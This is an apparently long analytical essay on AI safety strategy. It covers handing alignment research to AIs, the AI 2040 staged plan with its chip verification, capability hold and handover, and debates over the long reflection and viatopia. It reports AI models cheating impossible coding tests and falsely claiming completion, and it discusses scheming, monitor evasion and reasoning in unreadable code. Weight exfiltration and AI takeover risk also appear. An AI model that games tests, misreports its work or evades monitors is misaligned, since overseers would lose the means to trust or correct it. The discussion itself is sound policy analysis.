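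Current AI errors are often easy to catch. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished 29% of the time. Stronger models have since replaced both. AIs may therefore misreport their work when a task is too hard. These errors are easy to catch because evaluators know the tasks are impossible, but they have no known answer to check a misleading argument about a future model's alignment against.

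Even correct papers can add up to a false conclusion if they share an assumption. Suppose ten papers report favourable results about a new model. If the model isn't scheming, each result is certain to be favourable, and if it is scheming, each has a 50% chance. Starting from even odds and treating the papers as independent, the chance that the model is scheming falls to:

1 ÷ (1 + 2^10) ≈ 0.1%

Now suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how AIs behave, and that theory has a 10% chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, the results come out favourable whether or not the AI is scheming. The chance of scheming is then about 9%, more than 90 times as high, although no individual paper contains a mistake. Copies of one model are especially likely to share assumptions because they have the same training.

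Most sciences correct such errors eventually. Physicists believed in the aether, a substance thought to carry light, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon it. But a developer may not get a second attempt at a safety assessment, because if it relies on a wrong one, it could release a misaligned model before anyone finds the error.

Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to train AIs for this work. Developers can train them on similar tasks that people can mark, and hope the skill carries over, or break a hard judgement into easier ones. Neither method is ready, because nobody can yet reliably predict what will carry over, and existing ways of dividing up a judgement don't handle shared assumptions when the parts are recombined. Bowkis and colleagues suggest practising on finished research whose results the AIs haven't seen, and having one team hide errors in a body of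 papers for another to find. Reed (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, one of the paper's four authors, thinks AI companies' plans might work but sees no compelling evidence that they will keep working once AIs surpass human level.

### Whether a handoff needs a solution first

Clymer summarises a related objection from Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher John Wentworth as "garbage in, garbage out". The objection is that developers want AIs to do this research because they can't do it themselves, so they can't reliably grade the results. In 2021, for example, informed people couldn't tell whether Yudkowsky or Christiano was right about how suddenly AI would advance. AIs could produce equally reasonable arguments for both sides of the next such disagreement.

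Clymer proposes grading AIs on how they reach their conclusions, not on whether people agree with them. Trainers would reward AIs for responding sensibly to evidence and for identifying what they don't know. They would choose questions on which the graders have no strong views, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment, and avoid topics like gun control. Several AIs with slightly different training would then debate the important decisions. To check that this works, developers could withhold everything published after 2020 from the AIs and see whether they rediscover the main results.

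The method depends on good habits carrying over from easy questions to hard ones, and Clymer agrees that it fails if the AIs are seeking approval or scheming. One critic in the comments says that AIs may be able to tell original research from questions that people already know how to grade. Another doubts that a group of AIs with vaguely good intentions would keep one another on course, since groups of people often abandon their original goals. Clymer replies that human institutions have tended to improve over time and that AIs could be better aligned than most people. The history of human institutions is weak evidence that AIs would stay on course, because AIs could go wrong in ways that people never have.

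Some critics conclude that people can't safely hand off the work until they have solved alignment. People would first have to tell good research from research that is merely plausible, and build AIs whose descendants stay aligned. The critics see these two problems as the core of aligning superintelligence.

The reply is that people have to solve these problems only for AIs at about human level, which are easier to test, and that those AIs can then solve them for the next generation. This difference matters, but only if the first AIs are in the basin. In the example with 10 flaws, AIs that removed half of the inherited flaws could finish the work, while those that removed 5% only postponed the failure. So the critics are right that people need evidence of stability across generations before they hand over the work, even if they don't need a complete theory of it.

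Greenblatt thinks the main source of risk depends on the developer. On the default path, somewhat more of the risk comes from AIs that aren't aligned, wise or competent enough than from scheming. For a developer that tries hard and has a lead of months, most of the remaining risk comes from scheming. A careful company could therefore greatly reduce the danger from plausible but wrong research and still face a serious risk from scheming.

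AIs could also speed up safety research without a handoff. One commenter on Clymer's post thinks cheap AIs that can complete week-long machine-learning tasks, but have no interesting ideas of their own, might make safety work 5 to 10 times as fast. Another replies that this would require AIs to do more than 90% of the work, because communication also takes time, and doubts that such tasks make up that much of alignment research. But if the first commenter is right, a company with a year to spare could do 5 to 10 years' worth of research before it had to trust an AI's judgement.

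### Taking the work back

Greenblatt expects companies to deny that they are handing work over to AIs, because it sounds frightening, while still letting AIs act unchecked wherever that makes money. They would then take on most of the risk of a handoff without preparing the AIs for the safety work that could reduce it. A company might also train its AIs not to mention unwelcome facts, such as the company's recklessness, which would damage the honesty that a handoff depends on.

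The company could ignore the AIs' advice too. Greenblatt gives the example of leaders who prefer a 90% chance of building superintelligence themselves, with a 30% risk of an AI takeover, to a 20% chance of building it with no risk. If their AIs recommended a slowdown, these leaders might tell them to continue. A handoff rule should therefore specify whether the company must follow a recommendation to stop, and who can enforce it.

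The AIs might also want to hand the work back to humans. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* (2026) suggests that they could be unable to make more capable versions trustworthy, or could discover that they are misaligned and be honest enough to say so. It advises against dismantling human decision-making institutions during the handoff. Greenblatt also wants the AIs to keep checking how the handoff is going and to bring people back if that would be safer.

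Resuming control would be hard for people who had stopped following the research. After four months of AI research at 50 times human speed, they would have almost 17 years of work to catch up on. The company would need to keep some researchers informed throughout, and the AIs would have to slow down enough for those researchers to understand the decisions they might inherit.

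## A staged plan worked through: AI 2040

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, combines an international agreement, a hold and a handoff as stages of one plan. Its scenario, called Plan A, is a recommendation rather than a forecast. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 by default, but the US and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. Thomas Larsen led the project, and his five co-authors include Lifland, Greenblatt and Kokotajlo.

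*AI 2040* sets out its scenario year by year, on the view that many plans turn out to be unworkable once someone details what carrying them out would involve. Kokotajlo calls this "scenario scrutiny" on Lawfare's podcast *Scaling Laws*. In the scenario, the US government makes the choices *AI 2040* recommends, while other governments follow their own interests and cheat when it benefits them.

The table follows the summary of the stages in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) by Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario but isn't listed as an author. Some of the fallbacks come from the authors' replies to readers and from an interview with Kokotajlo.

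| Stage | Condition for moving on | Who judges | If the condition isn't met |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China deal, around 2030 | Each side can locate and inspect nearly all of the other's AI chips | Each government, through its own inspectors | The race continues, or governments shut AI development down |
| Jointly raised capability ceiling, early 2030s | Stronger AIs would still be under control | Both governments, which raise the ceiling together | The hold starts at a lower level |
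| Hold at top human expert level, from the mid-2030s | The AIs do honest safety research | Alexander names no judge | The hold lasts longer |
| Safety research by those AIs | People are very certain that the AIs are fully aligned | Alexander names no judge | The hold continues, indefinitely if necessary |
| Handover of certain powers, around 2040 | An alignment method provably works for superintelligence | The AIs advise on the timing | Everyone waits, until 2100 if necessary |

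### A deal that survives cheating

In the scenario, AI is the main issue in the 2028 US election, and the next president offers China joint regulation. Neither government trusts the other, so the deal has to protect each side even if the other cheats as much as it can. They take joint control of the supply of new chips, which is feasible because only a few companies design or make them. They also trace existing chips through customer records and the huge electricity use of large data centres, and move them to sites that both sides inspect. According to Alexander, AI 2040 expects 98.5% of existing chips to be found.

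The monitoring technology would take another year or two to develop. 80,000 Hours' interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, puts the cost of the first equipment at less than $10 billion and says monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Each country would regulate its own companies and check on the others, with no global regulator.

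Companies would also have to publish how they train their models, though customers' conversations would stay private. Outsiders could then spot dangerous practices, and other companies could catch up, so nobody would gain an overwhelming lead.

If the deal collapsed after years of chip production, the race could resume with 10 or even 100 times as much computing power as before. The plan therefore puts new data centres where the rival can destroy them without bloodshed, such as American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. The governments also try to get most of their progress from more chips and little from better algorithms, because researchers would still know the algorithms if the deal failed and the chips were destroyed.

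AI 2040 also includes short scenarios in which the US and China reach no deal because the US won't let China verify American compliance. In one, Plan C, a responsible company leads its rivals by 1 to 12 months and uses most of that lead to work on safety. The *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises what Greenblatt and Larsen call a very rough draft of advice for such a company. The company would pause at the minimum capability that Greenblatt recommends for a handoff, here called "Min-H", and hand over before its lead ran out.

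Greenblatt and Larsen also define "Max-C", the highest level at which people can still control the AIs. If Max-C were below Min-H, they would accept some risk of losing control on the way to Min-H, because stopping earlier would leave less time to prepare the handoff. They say a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome of Plan C. The company could instead stop, let its competitors overtake it, and work only on safety methods that the new leader could use, but Greenblatt and Larsen expect most chief executives to refuse.

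### The hold

With a deal in place, the two governments raise the ceiling on AI capability during the early 2030s and stop at what AI 2040 calls "top-expert-dominating AI", which is as good as the best human experts but faster and cheaper. The hold applies only to capability, so companies can keep making copies of these AIs and putting them to work.

AI 2040 sets the hold at this level because its authors think people can still control such AIs. Kokotajlo argues that when a task is within human ability, an expert can look at what the AI did and say what it should have done. Nobody could reliably do that for a superintelligence. One reader of the plan doubted that people would still be in charge after years of living with millions of human-level AIs. The AI Futures Project replied that if control fails before AIs reach top expert level, the hold should start at a lower level where control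 does work. This fallback is sensible, but it relies on someone noticing the failure in time.

The economy grows so fast during the hold that governments limit growth to one doubling a year. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group are "not exactly de-growthers". By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs, and everyone receives a dividend from AI production. Because the dividend makes voters much richer, they have less reason to demand an early end to the hold.

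### The research it makes time for

The safety work starts with control. Several AIs trained by different companies watch everything an AI does, while other AIs practise getting past the monitors so that people can fix the gaps. Alexander adds that data centres would have such slow outside connections that copying a model out would take decades. AI 2040 also proposes offering to trade with an AI that escaped or nearly escaped, so that it would have a reason to cooperate.

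Kokotajlo expects these checks to show that the AIs are still somewhat misaligned. Researchers would then change the training, see how the AIs' behaviour changed, and look inside the models to find out why. He gives two examples of how the extra time would help. Companies in a race train on some coding tasks that an AI can pass only by cheating, because cleaning up the data isn't their highest priority. They may also be tempted to let AIs reason in an internal code that people can't read. If that were five times as efficient as reasoning in words, a company that refused would quickly fall behind in a race, but not during a hold.

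Kokotajlo thinks a couple of years and huge investment could produce AIs that are "non-robustly virtuous". They would understand honesty and act on it, and tests of their internal workings would find no hidden plans. But nobody could prove that they would stay honest in new situations, or that the AIs they built would be honest too.

Their job would be to find a more robust solution, perhaps a new kind of AI whose alignment people can prove. Kokotajlo imagines a billion of them thinking at 100 times human speed, which is 100 billion years of thought per year. If a million people reviewed the work full-time, they would have about a minute for each year of AI thought. The hold therefore doesn't remove the need to trust the AIs, but it gives people several years to find out whether they should. If alignment at this level takes longer than AI 2040 expects, the same plan would be stretched over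 more years.

### What passes to the AIs

In AI 2040, people give the AIs what Alexander calls the sovereignty layer of government once they are very certain that the AIs are fully aligned. AI 2040 guesses this could happen around 2040. Elected or appointed leaders still make policy, but an AI controls the nuclear missiles and refuses to launch them for someone attempting a coup. Greenblatt's handoff, by contrast, keeps the AIs corrigible to a group of people. An AI that can refuse a president's order isn't fully corrigible, so a mistake about its values would be much harder to reverse.

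Countries, companies or individuals would probably choose the values of their own AIs, and the AIs would settle conflicts by bargaining with one another. A fully aligned AI could therefore have different values in each country. Two governments could each be certain that their own AIs were aligned and still object to the other's.

Building superintelligence is a separate decision with a higher standard. A method that makes expert-level AIs trustworthy may not work for much smarter ones, so the AIs have to find one that provably does. In the scenario, they start building superintelligence soon after the handover, but Alexander says this is only for the sake of the story. If they say they need until 2100 to be sure, he thinks people should give them that long.

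A commenter asked why the handover has to happen so quickly if everything is going well by 2038. Alexander would answer that the handover makes a longer wait safe, because until then people can break the deal.

### Why the delay has a limit

Alexander gives several reasons to finish the work within a few decades. The first is that treaties lapse. The nuclear arms treaties between the US and Russia lasted a few decades before the last expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. AI 2040 puts the chance that the deal in Plan A dissolves or seriously weakens before 2040 at about 50%. If that risk were constant from 2030, the deal would have a 25% chance of lasting until 2050 and less than a 1% chance of lasting until 2100.

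The plan also has to allow for the 1.5% of chips that inspectors may never find. According to Alexander, AI 2040 calculates that a secret project using them would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly improve themselves. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project said one such project would have the equivalent of about 500,000 H100 chips, while the world would have about 200 million at the start of 2029, roughly half of them used for AI research.

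The project would therefore have 1/200 of the computing power that everyone else was using for research in 2029. By the estimate that Carlsmith cites, the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every 8 months. If all the new algorithms reached the project, it could match the research capacity of 2029 after:

log₂(200) × 8 months ≈ 5 years

If regulation made algorithms improve half as fast, this would take about 10 years. Superintelligence would take longer, so AI 2040's estimate is plausible if regulation works. But 1.5% of 200 million chips is 3 million, and a project that got all of them would need only 3.4 years, or 6.7 years if algorithms improved half as fast. So how long the delay can last depends heavily on how many of the missing chips a single project gets.

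AI 2040 puts the chance that a secret project reaches top expert level undetected before 2040 at around 10%. It predicts that by then, lie detectors and better verification will make it possible to be very confident that no such project exists.

Better chips and algorithms also threaten the deal, because once a university's computers are powerful enough to train a dangerous AI, inspectors can't find everyone who might be doing it. Alexander also counts the background danger from nuclear war and engineered pandemics, though this argument isn't in the main scenario.

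### How the limit fits an open-ended hold

80,000 Hours says the pause can continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. This is compatible with the limit, because the limit describes how long the rules are likely to last and doesn't require anyone to build superintelligence by a given date. But if the deal collapsed in 2045, permission to extend the pause would be of little use in 2060.

The earlier rule for timing a launch shows how the two interact. A 50% chance of collapse over ten years is a continuous rate of about 0.069 a year. Suppose half of all collapses end in catastrophe, a successful handover ends the danger, and safety research cuts the risk of the handover at a rate of 0.3 a year. The best time for the handover is when its risk has fallen to:

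(0.5 × 0.069) ÷ (0.3 + 0.069) ≈ 9%

If aligned AIs then reduced the rate of collapse to 0.001 a year, the same calculation would give a threshold of about 0.2% for superintelligence. This supports Alexander's view that people can reasonably wait much longer after the handover than before it.

It also reveals a conflict in the plan. It is hard to call people very certain that the AIs are aligned if they still see a 9% risk. If the deal is failing and the risk is still 9%, people should wait according to the condition for the handover, but go ahead according to the argument for limiting delay. Alexander's summary doesn't specify how certain people have to be in that case, so the two governments would have to agree on a figure before they needed it.

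### Whether governments would agree

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that verification doesn't settle which country ends up more powerful. China would welcome access to American algorithms and time to catch up, but those are the concessions the US is most likely to reject. China would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment.

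Another critic points out that the plan may be good for China without being good for its leaders. It would make ordinary citizens much richer while reducing their leaders' power. The AI Futures Project replied that the leaders' alternative is to lose the race to the US, after which they could lose their power or even their lives. That is a good reason for them to want some deal, but only if they believe superintelligence is close, and the AI Futures Project concedes that Beijing doesn't yet treat it that way.

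The plan leaves the AI companies in private hands, but a reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks the US government would take them over if it became convinced that superintelligence was near. A commenter in the EA Forum thread on *AI 2040* doubts that something so strange can persuade politicians at all.

Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he somewhat regrets that nothing important happens in the scenario before the deal with China. He now thinks the US should regulate its own companies first, which would make a deal more likely. Regulation would also slow China down, because Chinese progress largely builds on American progress. Timing also matters, because in July his median estimate for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, but the scenario's verification system isn't ready until 2030.

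### New algorithms and ambiguous evidence

One commenter expects researchers to discover a method so efficient that modest hardware is enough for superintelligence. Plan A would then make things worse, because it requires companies to publish their research. The commenter would ban researchers from sharing advances in AI. The AI Futures Project answers that companies will invest less in new algorithms if they can't keep them secret, and that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. It is open to stricter rules if there is enough political support. Lower investment would slow steady improvement, but it would do little to prevent the single breakthrough the commenter expects.

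Another commenter doubts that governments could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two. He imagines an Indian company that publishes a vague paper about a new training method. Its model seems slightly smarter but scores no better on standard tests. American regulators are busy with complaints about biased models and a data centre that harms fish, and by the time they act, other companies have copied the method. Months later, some test results suggest that the models may be more inclined to scheme. To reverse the change, the president would have to threaten other countries because of a test result that might be meaningless.

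This criticism is a serious one for the jointly raised ceiling, because each government can interpret ambiguous evidence in its own companies' favor. Publishing the research lets more people examine the evidence but doesn't make it clearer. The governments could reduce the problem by agreeing in advance which test results would freeze the ceiling.

The same commenter would rather destroy many of the existing chips, along with the factories and machines that make them. He thinks rebuilding the industry and training advanced AI again would take 10 to 20 years, so it would be much less dangerous if the deal collapsed. One of the plan's authors replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried that a secret project with 100,000 chips, which would have little strategic value under Plan A, could be decisive in a world that had given up its other chips.

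### Philosophy, and the authors' own doubts

After the handover, the AIs help people settle questions such as what counts as torture and how to divide up space. A commenter objected that the plan seems to assume superintelligence will be good at philosophy without explaining how. One author conceded how difficult this may be and wished the team had thought about it more carefully. The main hope in Plan A is that many people will make progress on this while working with human-level AIs for years. Those years would help, but none of the handover conditions specifically tests whether the AIs have become good at philosophy.

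AI 2040 puts the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5 to 20%. Even if it does, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% risk of total catastrophe. He compares the plan to playing Russian roulette with everyone, but still considers it the least bad plan he knows. Together, the two estimates imply a 4 to 17% chance that the world adopts the plan and avoids catastrophe.

He thinks human researchers alone probably couldn't solve alignment in a decade, but a huge number of honest, expert-level AIs plausibly could in a few years. He thinks governments would probably have enough time if they carried out Plan A very well. But he considers that unlikely, so overall he thinks people are "not going to solve these problems in time".

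## Deciding what follows safety, and when reflection ends

If people solve these problems in time, they will have a safe world but no agreed plan for it. William MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded the effective altruism movement, argues in *Better Futures* (2025) that choosing that plan well matters even more than surviving. He supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century and that, if it does, its future will be only 10% as good as the best feasible one. Guaranteeing survival would then add 2% of the best future's value (0.2 × 0.1), while guaranteeing a surviving humanity the best future would add 72% (0.8 × 0.9). The 10% is less certain than the 80%, because it depends on the view that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value.

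MacAskill and Toby Ord proposed the long reflection as a way to make that plan. Once humanity had reached existential security, it would work out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible.

### What may happen and what must wait

The main reason to wait is that confident, intelligent people have often been badly wrong about ethics. In a 2018 interview included in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), MacAskill gives the example of Aristotle, who thought hard about morality and still defended slavery. People today are probably making mistakes that are just as serious. If humanity spreads across the galaxy before correcting these mistakes, it might never be able to correct them.

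In the comments on Wei Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), Ord explains that only radical technologies and choices, such as superintelligence or settling the galaxy, would have to wait. People would delay each one until they were sure the risk was low, had found a safer version, or had learned that the risk was unavoidable. They could then go ahead if they thought it was worth it. Ordinary invention and politics would continue, and so would science, because people need to know what is physically possible before they can choose well.

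Ord doesn't want a formal procedure. He thinks that philosophy, politics, religion and civil society have produced great moral progress over three thousand years without one, and that a formal structure might make it easier to get stuck.

He pictured the reflection happening before superintelligence, and thinks MacAskill did too. Narrower tools, such as theorem provers, could help people think without the risk of building something smarter than they are. But in 2018 MacAskill also described reflecting with "vast intelligence compared to what we have now", perhaps with AIs running the economy. The AIs would offer moral arguments while people kept the final judgement, or handed it over very gradually. MacAskill thought it would be reckless to tell the AIs to work out what is right and then do it.

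### How long it would take

EA Forum's *Long reflection* lists proposed lengths for the reflection that range from centuries to millions of years. MacAskill's 10,000 years would be 0.001% of a billion-year future, the same share as about seven hours of an 80-year life. Ord now thinks the ideal length is thousands of years, and calculates that humanity could wait up to millions of years before losing an appreciable fraction of its future.

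One defender of MIRI's plan thinks these figures are far too high, because copies of human minds running fast on computers could finish the whole reflection in a few calendar years without being any less thorough. The last column of the table assumes the copies run 10,000 times as fast as people, the speed in Arbital's example of the copied researchers.

| Length | Proposed by | Chance of surviving it at a risk of 1 in 1,000 per century | Calendar time for fast minds |
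|---|---|---|---|
| 500 years | Ord ("centuries (or more)") | 99.5% | 18 days |
| 10,000 years | MacAskill | 90% | 1 year |
| 50,000 years | Global Priorities Institute, Oxford ("tens of thousands") | 61% | 5 years |
| 1 million years | MacAskill, in another interview | 0.005% | 100 years |

At that speed, a few calendar years would contain tens of thousands of years of thought, so the two sides may want a similar amount of thinking and disagree mainly about how fast it can happen.

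Running minds faster speeds up argument, but reflection also needs things that it doesn't speed up. People often learn that a moral idea is wrong by living with its results or hearing objections from those it harms. One commenter on Dai's essay adds that societies correct themselves through many people with different blind spots. A billion copies of a few minds would have far fewer perspectives. The people still living at normal speed would also have to understand the conclusions well enough to accept them.

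### A second stopping problem

Binder's rule for timing a launch also applies here, with the chance of choosing bad values in place of the launch risk. Suppose that chance is 90% today, reflection halves it every 1,000 years, and the risk of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 per century. Reflection should then end when the chance of choosing badly has fallen to:

0.00001 ÷ (0.00001 + 0.00069) ≈ 1.4%

This takes about 6,000 years. If reflection halved the chance every century, it would take about 930 years.

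Nobody can measure the chance of choosing bad values, and a society that had chosen them might be content with them. People would therefore need an indirect test of whether they had reflected enough.

One possible point to end reflection is when people's moral views converge. If billions of well-informed people who started with different views ended up with the same one, that would be some evidence that it was right. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill, gives several reasons to doubt that this will happen. Most current agreement is about things like health and wealth, which help with almost any goal. Someone who values only pleasure and someone who values only satisfied preferences both want to cure disease, but with advanced technology they might want to create completely different kinds of lives. People have also done very little moral reflection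 so far, so views that are close now could move far apart with more of it, like two walkers who set off from the same place in slightly different directions.

Convergence can also happen for the wrong reasons. The Mormon church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president announced a revelation against it after intense pressure from the US government. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. The change may well have been an improvement, but the agreement that followed is weak evidence of that. Convergence would be stronger evidence if separate societies with different AI advisers reached the same view without putting pressure on one another.

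A second possible test is whether the parties can agree on a deal, even if they disagree about values. MacAskill thinks this is the most promising route. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he imagines one group that cares mostly about the Earth and another that wants as many happy lives as possible. If the first group keeps the Earth and the second settles distant stars, each might get 99.99% of what it wants.

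Deals are much harder when both groups want the same resources. Suppose two equally powerful groups want to fill the universe with different kinds of happiness, and each thinks the other's kind is worth a tenth as much as its own. If they split everything equally, each gets 55% of what it wants (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1). They could do better with a hybrid kind of happiness that each valued at more than 55% of its own kind, but MacAskill guesses that there usually isn't one.

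Moorhouse and MacAskill also warn that groups could gain resources by threatening to create things that others hate, much like the 1% in Cederborg's example. Anyone who can't take part in the negotiations may get nothing. This includes chickens, and it could include digital minds designed never to complain about how people treat them. According to Will Aldred's *Long Reflection Reading List* (2024), there is hardly any discussion of how to divide the universe's resources or combine everyone's preferences.

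A third option is to stop when people have run out of arguments. They could measure how often new evidence or reasoning still changes anyone's mind, and continue until it rarely does. But people might also stop changing their minds because they no longer listen. MacAskill points out that believers may refuse to consider a rival view, and future technology could let them alter their own minds so that they never consider it.

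A long period without important new arguments is also limited evidence that none remain. If such arguments arrive at a steady average rate, a thousand years without one rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one every 330 years. Another commenter on Dai's essay compares reflection to factorising a huge number. Someone finds the factors 2 and 7, searches for a century without finding another, and wrongly concludes that the rest is prime. Mathematicians can quickly test whether a number is prime, but ethics has no equivalent test. A third commenter objects that the number has a correct factorisation whatever method people use, whereas values may be whatever the right kind of reflection produces. Even then, people would have to know that they had chosen the right kind.

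The last candidate, a fixed term, is the easiest to check. But nobody knows the right length in advance, and people who like their current position can wait for the term to end. If the question is still open on the last day, society has to act on an answer it doesn't trust.

A better rule might combine several tests. Reflection could continue while people in separate societies were still changing their minds, up to a maximum term. If they had not reached a deal by then, a settlement agreed in advance would take effect. But that settlement would reflect who had power at the start, and any group that liked it would have a reason to block every other deal.

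### Security may force the choices early

In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Felix Stocker (2020) doubts that humanity can eliminate existential risk before making decisions with lasting consequences. Becoming safe might require choosing to form a world government, settle space or change the human mind, and the long reflection is supposed to inform such choices. For example, a surveillance system that prevents anyone from building a dangerous weapon could also discourage people from questioning the government.

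Dai thinks Ord has the order wrong for a different reason. People lack a workable moral theory, overestimate their skill at philosophy and strategy, and are easy to manipulate. They could therefore ruin the reflection even after dealing with every other danger, for instance by ending it too early. Dai concludes that humanity can be secure only once it has largely corrected its own flaws. Ord replies that people should first deal with the current dangers and build good defences against future ones. He expects threats to the reflection to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them, though he admits that dividing the process into two separate stages is a simplification.

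The objection is much stronger against some safety measures than others. A stockpile of vaccines commits later generations to very little, while an AI that nobody can overrule commits them to nearly everything. MacAskill lists commitments that are explicitly temporary as one way to keep options open, but temporary protection can lapse. If 10,000 years of reflection depends on a treaty that countries renew every 50 years, and each renewal has a 99% chance of success, the treaty has only a 13% chance of lasting that long.

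### A pause that nobody can end

In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021), the economist Robin Hanson argues that small choices often add up, within a few decades, to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. To prevent such changes for centuries, a world government would need far more control than it takes to prevent nuclear war or pandemics. People would get used to this static world and might come to see it as ideal. If ending it required a strong consensus, any small group could block the change, and the static world might last forever.

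Ord calls this a straw man, because neither he nor MacAskill proposed banning all change. His reply rebuts the claim that everything would have to stop, but someone still has to decide which changes are radical. A habit of relying on AI for moral advice, for instance, could spread through millions of small choices and become nearly impossible to reverse.

The veto is also a problem for Ord's narrower version. If 200 governments must all approve ending the reflection, and each independently has a 98% chance of approving, the chance that it ends is less than 2%. The rule could require near-unanimity for the first few centuries and a smaller majority later. This makes a permanent pause less likely, but a majority that wants to act now has less reason to listen to the minority if it knows it will eventually win. One defender of the reflection replies that a permanent pause would be better than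 extinction. That is a reason to accept some risk of a permanent pause, but only if the danger of acting early is large.

### Thinking without feedback

Larks, a writer on the EA Forum, worries that stagnation would make people worse at reasoning. War and commerce punish people who misunderstand the world. Without that pressure, ideas might spread mainly because they are fun to believe or help people show off to their friends. If the economy couldn't grow, people could get richer only at someone else's expense, so they would have an incentive to use moral arguments as propaganda. Japan closed itself to most of the world for over two centuries, and Larks knows of no great advance that came from it.

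Ord's version avoids part of this problem because ordinary technology and trade continue. But growth can't last through the longer reflections that have been proposed. An economy growing at 2% a year would be about 400 million times as large after 1,000 years and 10^86 times as large after 10,000. The observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Larks's worry is therefore much more serious for a reflection of 10,000 years than for one of a few centuries.

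Competition is also a poor guide to some moral questions. Slave owners could profit, and farms profit from chickens whether or not the chickens suffer. Practical work may teach people to reason carefully, but it won't necessarily show them whom they are harming.

### Asking a superintelligence instead

A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked whether a safe, aligned superintelligence would answer these questions much better than people could. It would probably be better at moral reasoning. Bostrom once compared the greatest human philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, barely able to do it at all. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that each person could eventually have AIs run billions of simulated reflections, each covering millions of years.

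This is a strong argument against a fixed period of thousands of years, but people would still need to make a decision. People who start from different values could get different answers from equally good advisers. They could also accept an answer and then ignore it, which MacAskill considers the most likely failure. He says people already do this when they find the arguments for vegetarianism convincing but keep eating meat.

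Dai adds that nobody understands what makes philosophical reasoning good, so people may not be able to tell whether an AI has learned it. An AI aligned with people as they are now could inherit their flaws. The objection also assumes that the superintelligence already exists and is safe. For anyone still deciding whether to build it, its possible help with ethics is one more benefit to weigh against the danger.

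### Viatopia

MacAskill (2026) has since proposed a broader goal, viatopia, which *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* defines as "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future". The name means "by way of this place". He compares reaching it to lost travellers climbing to higher ground to look around before they choose a route.

The long reflection is one possible viatopia. Another is the philosopher Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia", in which communities try out different ways of life, people can leave any community, and no community can impose its vision on the others. A viatopia needn't last long, because superintelligence might complete the necessary thinking quickly.

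Utopians choose an ideal society and aim straight for it, but later generations have usually found those ideals appalling. A utopian who believed that only happiness matters might build an AI to maximise happiness and give it control of the world. Others reject grand visions and fix the most urgent problems one at a time, which is called protopianism or piecemeal engineering. They might build superintelligence as fast as possible to cure diseases. Someone aiming for viatopia would accept slower cures to avoid getting permanently stuck in a bad future.

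MacAskill suggests that a viatopia would have things useful for almost any goal, including wealth, scientific knowledge and a very low risk of catastrophe. It would also keep many futures possible and let better arguments win over time. In the interview he compares this to the US Constitutional Convention, whose delegates agreed on procedures that left later generations free to experiment.

His formal definition is a society whose expected value is at least 50% of that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. A best feasible outcome is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. A society with a 60% chance of a future 90% as good as that, and otherwise nothing of value, qualifies because its expected value is 54% of the best feasible outcome's. So does a society certain to get a future half as good as the best, although it isn't on track for a near-best future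 in the ordinary sense. The 50% is an estimate that an ideally well-informed observer would make, so real decision-makers would have to rely on the list of desirable conditions.

Some commenters question how useful the list is. David Mathers asks why people who are bad at describing utopia should be better at describing viatopia, and points out that the essay doesn't mention concentrated power. Dai objects that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better. Another commenter notes that someone fixing problems one at a time would want most of the same things.

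In the interview, MacAskill concedes that viatopia is mainly a framework for organising ideas, but he also wants it to include a wide distribution of power, because any single ruler would probably have the wrong values and face too little disagreement to correct them. He differs here from people who would concentrate power to get through the dangerous period. A stopping rule could check how widely power is distributed, and a project that passed every alignment test but left one person in control would fail.

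### Never settling on an answer

Another reader of Forethought's newsletter suggests aiming for viatopia "all the way down". Society would treat every answer about how to live as provisional, even after billions of years, and would always try to get better at improving itself. The reader fears that a viatopia might otherwise commit to a vision that seems magnificent but turns out to be a narrow dead end.

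This removes the need for a test that shows when reflection is complete, but society still has to decide which actions it can take before then. Nobody can call back self-replicating probes once they have left for another galaxy at close to the speed of light. Waiting also has permanent effects, because the expansion of the universe will carry some galaxies out of reach. The institutions that keep options open would have to last, so Hanson's worry about a permanent regime also applies to them.

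Society could keep the loss manageable by committing only part of its resources at a time. A commenter on Dai's essay similarly suggests starting with changes that almost everyone accepts, such as ending poverty, and not pushing any single set of values to its limit. This gives up some of the benefit if those values are right, but greatly reduces the damage if they are wrong.

### What each view means for AI development

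These views disagree about whether superintelligence should come before or after the reflection:

| View | When to stop building more capable AI | When to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Ord's long reflection | Before superintelligence | People find the risk low or unavoidable, and worth taking |
| Dai's self-correction | Before superintelligence | People have largely corrected their own flaws |
| MIRI's plan with a fast reflection | When a bounded AI can end the acute risk period | Fast-running minds have worked out what people want |
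| MacAskill's viatopia | Slow down or pause at about human level | An international convention agrees on the next steps |
| No final answer | Before any step that nobody could reverse | People can still correct or undo the result |

Dai's condition is the hardest to check. One commenter asked how anyone would know that humans were safe. Another suggested modelling the tension between technology and politics, testing the model against history, and waiting until it showed a stable system. Nobody has built such a model. Dai also accepts that the correction may never succeed.

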